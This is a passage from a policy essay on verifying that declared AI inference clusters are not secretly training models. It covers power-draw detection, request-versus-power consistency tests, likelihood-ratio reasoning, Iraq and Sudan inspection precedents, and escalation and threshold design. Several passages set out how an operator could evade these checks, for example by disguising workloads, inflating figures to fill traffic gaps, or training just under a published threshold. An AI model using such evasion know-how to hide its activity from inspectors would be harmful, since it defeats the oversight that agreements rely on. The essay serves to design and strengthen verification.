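Power is easier to measure without the operator's help, because an inspector could clamp a meter onto the cables that feed a building or a rack. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tried to detect training from such a reading alone.

In a large training run, power draw falls by roughly 30 per cent about once a second, when the chips stop computing to exchange results. Serving customers produces no such shared rhythm, because each group of chips starts and finishes requests continually. The rhythm of a real training run is harder to detect because it drifts, for example when one chip overheats and the rest wait for it. To allow for this drift, Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second pieces, looks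 for a strong frequency in each, and allows that frequency to move gradually from one piece to the next.

The method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs that the operator made no effort to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. This held for meters that take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent, so a meter designed for electricity bills would probably be too slow. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five minutes means about three false alarms a day for an honest operator. Combining the readings over a whole day reduced this to 3 in 2,000 simulated days.

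Kimpson and colleagues simulated all the power data. They based the simulation of training on published measurements, but they devised the simulation of inference themselves and have not compared it with a real service. Some lawful work might also trigger a false alarm, since groups of chips that only read prompts, or that process documents in bulk overnight, may have a regular cycle too.

When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the training run's share of the load to as little as a fifth, their method still detected it in every simulated trace. A large run might therefore remain visible in a building where customers really did use 80 per cent of the chips. However, if the agreement allows some smaller training runs, those would have their own rhythm, and they say the method can't identify which run a signal comes from or how big that run is. The method also detects only training that proceeds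 in regular steps, so it would probably miss the long stretches of reinforcement learning in which the model generates text.

Both classifiers do worse when an operator disguises its work. At worst, Kimpson and colleagues' classifier missed 73 per cent of five-minute periods and 13 per cent of day-long runs. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was right in 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest cases.

### Does power follow the requests?

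Comparing power draw with the number of requests is simpler and may be more useful for a consistency test. If the chips are serving customers, power should rise and fall with requests. The inspector already has the requests from the uplink, and even a slow meter would record the power well enough.

Kimpson and colleagues' assumptions make it possible to work out an example. Their simulated chip draws 250 watts when idle, about 675 watts on average when serving customers, and about 1,020 watts when training. Suppose all 10,000 chips serve customers at the afternoon peak and half of them are enough at four in the morning. The chips would draw about 6.8 megawatts in the afternoon. At night, the cluster would draw:

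- about 4.6 megawatts if the other 5,000 chips stood idle
- about 6.8 megawatts if they processed documents in bulk
- about 8.5 megawatts if they trained a model

In the last case, power would rise by a quarter while requests fell by half, and an operator that had declared only a customer service would have to explain why. Under an arrangement like DeepSeek's, the operator would attribute this to research, and the inspector could then ask which chips were involved and check their logs against the limits. If the operator said the chips were processing documents, the requests should appear on the uplink.

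Nobody seems to have tested on a real service whether power use follows user requests. Kimpson and colleagues kept the average serving load constant in their simulation, so it can't show this. The connection is probably loose, because a chip with ten customers may draw nearly as much power as one with a hundred, depending on how the operator groups the requests, and cooling uses more electricity on a hot day. The inspector would probably have to supervise the cluster for some time, with no training running, to learn how much power a given number of tokens normally takes.

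Even then, variation in load would hide small jobs. A thousand chips that trained instead of standing idle would add about 17 per cent to the night-time load in the example, which should be noticeable. A hundred would add less than 2 per cent, but could reach the draft treaty's limit on further training of an existing model in 12 days.

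## How much should a pass or a failure count?

An inspector who has counted tokens, written to customers and metered the power has several results, any of which could be wrong. The likelihood ratio measures how far one result should change the inspector's mind. It is the probability of the result if the operator is cheating, divided by its probability if the operator is honest:

odds of cheating after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

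Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 5 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 19.

### What one result is worth

The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody has measured them for an AI cluster. Suppose 5 per cent of declared inference clusters hide a training run, and 70 per cent of those fail a test, as do 10 per cent of honest clusters. Of 1,000 clusters, 50 are cheating and 35 of them fail. So do 95 of the 950 honest clusters. A cluster that fails therefore has a 35 in 130 chance of hiding a training run, or about 27 per cent. Of the 870 that pass, 15 are cheating, which is under 2 per cent.

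The likelihood ratio is 7 for a failure (70 ÷ 10) and one third for a pass (30 ÷ 90). A failure justifies asking questions, but an inspector who accused every operator that failed would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

The inspector's initial suspicion matters as much as the test. The same failure would raise a suspicion of 1 per cent to only 7 per cent, and one of 20 per cent to 64 per cent. Two rival governments will rarely start with the same suspicion, so they can disagree in good faith about what a failed test means. They are more likely to agree on how often honest clusters fail, because they can measure that together on clusters both trust.

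### When two failures are really one

Suppose the cluster also fails a second test with the same error rates. If the tests are independent, the inspector multiplies the odds by 7 again, and the chance of hidden training rises to about 72 per cent. If the second failure always accompanies the first, it adds nothing and the chance stays at 27 per cent.

Token counts and revenue can easily be linked in this way. A building with few customers will have little traffic and little income, whether its other chips are idle or training a model. The inspector can make the same mistake by repeating one test. If the assumed number of tokens per chip is out of date, the cluster will fail for the same reason every month, so twelve monthly failures are hardly better evidence than one.

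Most real cases fall in between. If half of the honest clusters that failed the first test also fail the second, and 70 per cent of the cheating ones do, the probability that a cluster failing both is cheating is about 34 per cent.

The inspector should therefore choose a second test that the likeliest innocent explanation would pass. If the operator blames low traffic on idle chips, a power meter is a good choice, because idle chips draw much less power than chips in training. Suppose only 2 per cent of the honest clusters that failed the traffic test also failed on power. Two failures would then give about 93 per cent, more than two independent tests with the original error rates. (The published error rates for power meters come from simulations, so the 2 per cent is a guess.)

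### Honest clusters that would fail

At least five kinds of honest cluster would probably fail a traffic test. If each kind made up 2 per cent of honest clusters, five would account for the 10 per cent in the example.

| Honest cluster | What looks wrong | Evidence that would clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Newly opened | many chips, few customers | delivery and installation dates; traffic that grows from month to month; idle chips drawing little power |
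| Reserved but idle | a customer pays but sends few requests | the customer's own copy of the contract; payments traced to its business; low power draw |
| Batch work | no daily cycle, no need for quick answers, perhaps one customer | documents coming in and results going out; a customer that can describe the job; a rerun of sampled answers |
| Secret or on-premises customers | requests never cross the uplink | token counts at the edge of a separate group of chips; bandwidth limits on that group; a visit by a neutral body |
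| Losing users to a rival | traffic falls but the chips remain | app-use panels that record the same fall, starting when the rival launched; falling payments; falling power draw |

A crude test could also fail a global platform, whose traffic may have no daily cycle.

The claim that chips are idle is the easiest to check, because even a slow power meter would show the difference between idling and training. But the evidence applies only to the hours the meter covers, since idle chips could start training the next day. An operator that expects chips to stay idle for months could let inspectors switch them off and seal them.

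A company that has lost its users is in a more awkward position, because it will want to use its chips for something else. Its panels and payment records can show why traffic fell, but not what the chips are doing now.

Secret customers are the hardest case. A state that really runs inference for its defence ministry and a state that is training a model would both say they can't discuss the work, so the statement has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

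### Al Hakam: a purchase far too large for its stated use

Weapons inspectors have had to judge civilian explanations before. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and eliminate Iraq's biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared that a site called Al Hakam was a factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. It also said its military biology work had never gone beyond basic research by ten people.

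UNSCOM compared these claims with Iraq's purchases of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. It reported in April 1995 that an Iraqi state import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of medium in 1988 (United Nations, 1995). Iraq said the medium was for hospital laboratories, but by its own declarations the hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for four or five years, so hospitals could have used about a tonne before it expired.

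Other details pointed the same way. Hospitals normally buy medium in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram, because it spoils quickly once opened, but this medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most. Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake, but UNSCOM had evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had meanwhile kept buying small packs through its own import office.

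Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 tonnes to regional hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed both the material and the paperwork after the war. None had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad, and nobody had tried to resupply the hospitals from the remaining stock. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

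The plant itself didn't fit the animal-feed claim either. Its animal house had fine air filters suited to work with infectious material. Iraq said the plant was meant to be one of the world's largest factories of its kind, but could show no public announcement of it. Iraq had also falsified the stated destination of a fermenter bought for the site.

On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive biological weapons programme and had produced two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. On 17 August, ten days after the general who had run much of Iraq's weapons work left for Jordan, it admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. Iraq's revised figures for Al Hakam in 1990, which UNSCOM had not yet verified, were about 6,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,425 litres of anthrax, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General*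 (1995).

The purchase records gave the correct answer about Al Hakam, but an inspection of the building had not. According to a former UNSCOM official's account, summarised by CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological weapons, a 1994 internal inspection report concluded that nobody could use the site to produce biological weapons. That conclusion infuriated some of the team's inspectors. The report was a false pass, from a test of what the site could do and not of what Iraq had bought.

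Iraq also adjusted its story to fit what the inspectors knew. UNSCOM strongly suspected that Iraq's July 1995 draft account had manipulated the figures for agent production and medium use to make the missing 17 tonnes appear accounted for. Iraq had similarly declared that it destroyed 89 missiles when the true number was 83, to hide that it was building its own engines. An AI operator could inflate its figures for staff use or hidden reasoning by just enough to fill the gap in its traffic. An inspector can make this harder by having the operator commit to its figures before learning the size of the gap.

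An unexplained gap can also remain after the violation has ended. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion, heard from a former member of the programme that about 550 kilograms of the "lost" medium had gone into anthrax that Iraq never declared. The group saw only a very small chance that Iraq still had any of that anthrax by 2003, but it found no evidence that any had survived or that Iraq had destroyed it all. Iraq had destroyed much of its weapons material in secret in 1991, which made the quantities extremely hard to verify. An AI operator that deletes its logs could likewise be unable to show that it has stopped cheating.

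The comparison with AI clusters is weaker in three ways. Iraq's purchase was about 195 times what hospitals used in a year, whereas honest AI traffic can look 2.7 times too small, so a typical mismatch will be much less convincing. Growth medium is also a physical stock that inspectors could weigh and suppliers abroad could confirm, while an hour of computing leaves only records. UNSCOM also worked in a defeated country under sanctions and still needed four years to get an admission, while a hidden training run might need a few days.

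### Al-Shifa: a factory with real customers

On 20 August 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory near Khartoum, Sudan, with cruise missiles before anyone had tested the civilian explanation. The strike came 13 days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. President Bill Clinton said the factory was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and was "producing an ingredient essential for nerve gas." The D.C. Circuit set out these justifications in detail in *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010).

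The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent had taken for the CIA. It appeared to contain EMPTA, which can be used to make the nerve agent VX. Officials also said that the plant was heavily guarded and showed no sign of ordinary business, in effect claiming that it had failed a consistency test. A British engineer who had worked there during construction disputed that it was heavily guarded.

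The claim about ordinary business soon proved wrong. According to WSWS (1998), a socialist news site relaying a Los Angeles Times report, unnamed officials admitted that the White House and the Pentagon hadn't known the factory was Sudan's major producer of medicine for people and animals. The owners said it made more than half of the medicines used in the country. The appeals court accepted that figure only to decide whether it could hear the case. It then dismissed the case because courts don't review such military decisions, so it never ruled on whether the allegations were true.

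Scholars and journalists came to doubt them. Sudan's UN mission circulated a study by Michael Barletta of the Monterey Institute of International Studies in its *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan* (1998). Barletta found no evidence that the factory had ever helped make chemical weapons, and noted that the EMPTA might have come from storage or transport nearby. In late 1999, a commentator wrote in The Christian Science Monitor's *Bomb first, ask questions later?* that persuasive evidence had emerged that the plant made pharmaceuticals. Former officials kept defending the decision, some as late as 2004.

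Both sides could hold their positions because the plant's real customers were evidence against only part of the allegation. Finding its medicines across Sudan was strong evidence that the factory was not a sham. But the medicines would also be there if it made a small amount of a weapons chemical alongside them, so finding them has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between that possibility and a factory that made only medicine. A former White House official even used one sale against the plant, citing its $199,000 contract to supply Iraq with veterinary medicine under a UN relief programme as a sign of ties to Iraq.

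An inspection might have narrowed the dispute. Sudan asked for a Security Council resolution authorising one, but Human Rights Watch reported that the Council did not take up the matter. The United States also blocked an independent analysis of the soil sample.

The same reasoning applies to an AI cluster whose customers are real. Checking for customers beforehand would be easier than it was in Sudan, because an inspector can buy the service from abroad. However, training leaves no evidence like the soil sample. A mistaken pause can also be reversed by restarting the cluster, although its customers will have lost service in the meantime.

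### What should follow a failure

Baker and colleagues suggest steps that start with a request for clarification and end with partial penalties. Arms control already uses such requests. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can formally ask another about a suspicion, and the other has ten days to answer. In September 2026 the OPCW, which implements the convention, disclosed that several countries had asked Sudan about alleged chemical weapons use, according to The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry* (2026).

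The order of the steps affects whether the accused will cooperate. The United States had already imposed sanctions over similar allegations in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon* reports that Sudan denied the allegations and complained that Washington had not gone through the OPCW as required. In January 2025, the United States had also published no evidence for its claim. An accused government can then argue about procedure without ever addressing the facts.

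For an AI cluster, an escalation could run as follows.

1. The inspector gives the operator the figures, and the operator names a cause specific enough to check. "Internal use" isn't specific enough, but "4,000 chips reserved by this customer since March" is.
2. The operator documents that cause by a fixed deadline.
3. If it can't, inspectors get more access, limited to the unexplained chips: their logs, a larger sample of answers to rerun, and interviews with the staff who schedule the work.
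4. If doubts remain, inspectors make a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a place they choose, which the operator has agreed in advance not to refuse.

Whether an operator can explain a failure by the deadline is also evidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of honest operators that fail can document the cause in time, and 20 per cent of cheating ones can produce something convincing. If the probability of cheating was 27 per cent after the first failure, good documents would lower it to about 8 per cent, and missing the deadline would raise it to about 75 per cent.

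Ten days of questions is too long if nothing else changes, because 5,000 free chips could reach the draft treaty's limit for a new model in 2.3 days. The inspector should therefore first demand that the operator keep all logs and accept a temporary bandwidth limit on the unexplained chips. If the limit slowed a large run a hundredfold, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect, the operator would make only about 2.4 hours' worth of progress in ten days. The limit would not slow a model small enough to train in one rack, so an operator with racks that large would have to accept a pause or a quicker visit.

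A challenge inspection is easiest to accept if the agreement specifies in advance what inspectors may see. An honest company has good reason to refuse a rival state's inspectors if they can look at anything, so a refusal would mean little. It has much less reason to refuse if they may see only the scheduling logs and the cabling of one hall.

### Agreeing on the thresholds beforehand

An agreement can settle in advance how large a gap counts as a failure, how many failures trigger each step and how long the operator has to respond. This protects an honest operator from an inspector who lowers the threshold after seeing the data or treats any oddity as proof. A rule that allows one correction before moving to the next step would also stop an operator from answering each discovery with a new account. Iraq, for example, submitted a "full, final and complete" account of its biological programme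 in 1992, another in March 1995 and a third on 4 August 1995. Thirteen days later it told UNSCOM to disregard the third.

Inspectors also need a limit, because a determined inspector can always find another question. UNMOVIC, which took over from UNSCOM, grouped the open issues in Iraq into clusters and planned to select "key remaining disarmament tasks" from them to resolve early. With a finite list like this, the operator can complete the inspection.

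The rule for combining tests has a large effect. The table assumes three independent tests with the error rates used above and 5 per cent of clusters cheating.

| Rule for starting an investigation | Cheating clusters caught | Honest clusters investigated | Chance that an investigated cluster is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| any one test fails | 97% | 27% | 16% |
| at least two fail | 78% | 3% | 60% |
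| all three fail | 34% | 0.1% | 95% |

Each rule can trigger a different step. One failure could lead to questions, which take little effort. Two could lead to a deadline and more access, and three to a challenge inspection. If failures on different tests share a cause, the second and third rules will flag many more honest clusters than the table shows.

Setting the threshold requires data on genuine services. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 genuine inference clusters would fail, the parties would need to test about 300 clusters known to be genuine and see no failures. Repeated tests of the same cluster wouldn't count separately. Few companies have enough clusters, so the parties would probably have to pool theirs.

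Traffic can't support a threshold that also matches the size of the violation, though that would be ideal. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days in a month, and training a new model up to the draft treaty's limit takes about 11,700 of them, or 3.9 per cent. To rule out one such run by traffic alone, inspectors would have to account for 96 per cent of the chip-days, but honest services can appear to use less than half.

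If the threshold is published, a cheating operator knows how much it can hide. If traffic has to account for half of the chips, the operator can serve customers with 51 per cent, train on the rest and pass every month. The 70 per cent detection rate in the example would then be far too high. If cheating operators that know the threshold fail only 15 per cent of the time, a failure raises the suspicion from 5 to about 7 per cent and a pass lowers it to 4.7 per cent, so the test is almost worthless.

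The agreement could publish the rule, including the threshold, and keep the timing and choice of samples secret, such as which hours the inspector examines and which accounts send test requests. Keeping the threshold secret isn't a good solution, because honest operators couldn't prepare for it and an accused operator couldn't tell whether the inspector had followed the rule.

Another option is to publish a range and draw the threshold from it only after the operator has committed to its data. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent, an operator whose traffic accounts for 50 per cent has an even chance of failing each draw and would pass four monthly draws in a row about one time in 16. An honest operator at 55 per cent would also fail a quarter of its draws, so a failure near the line should lead only to questions.
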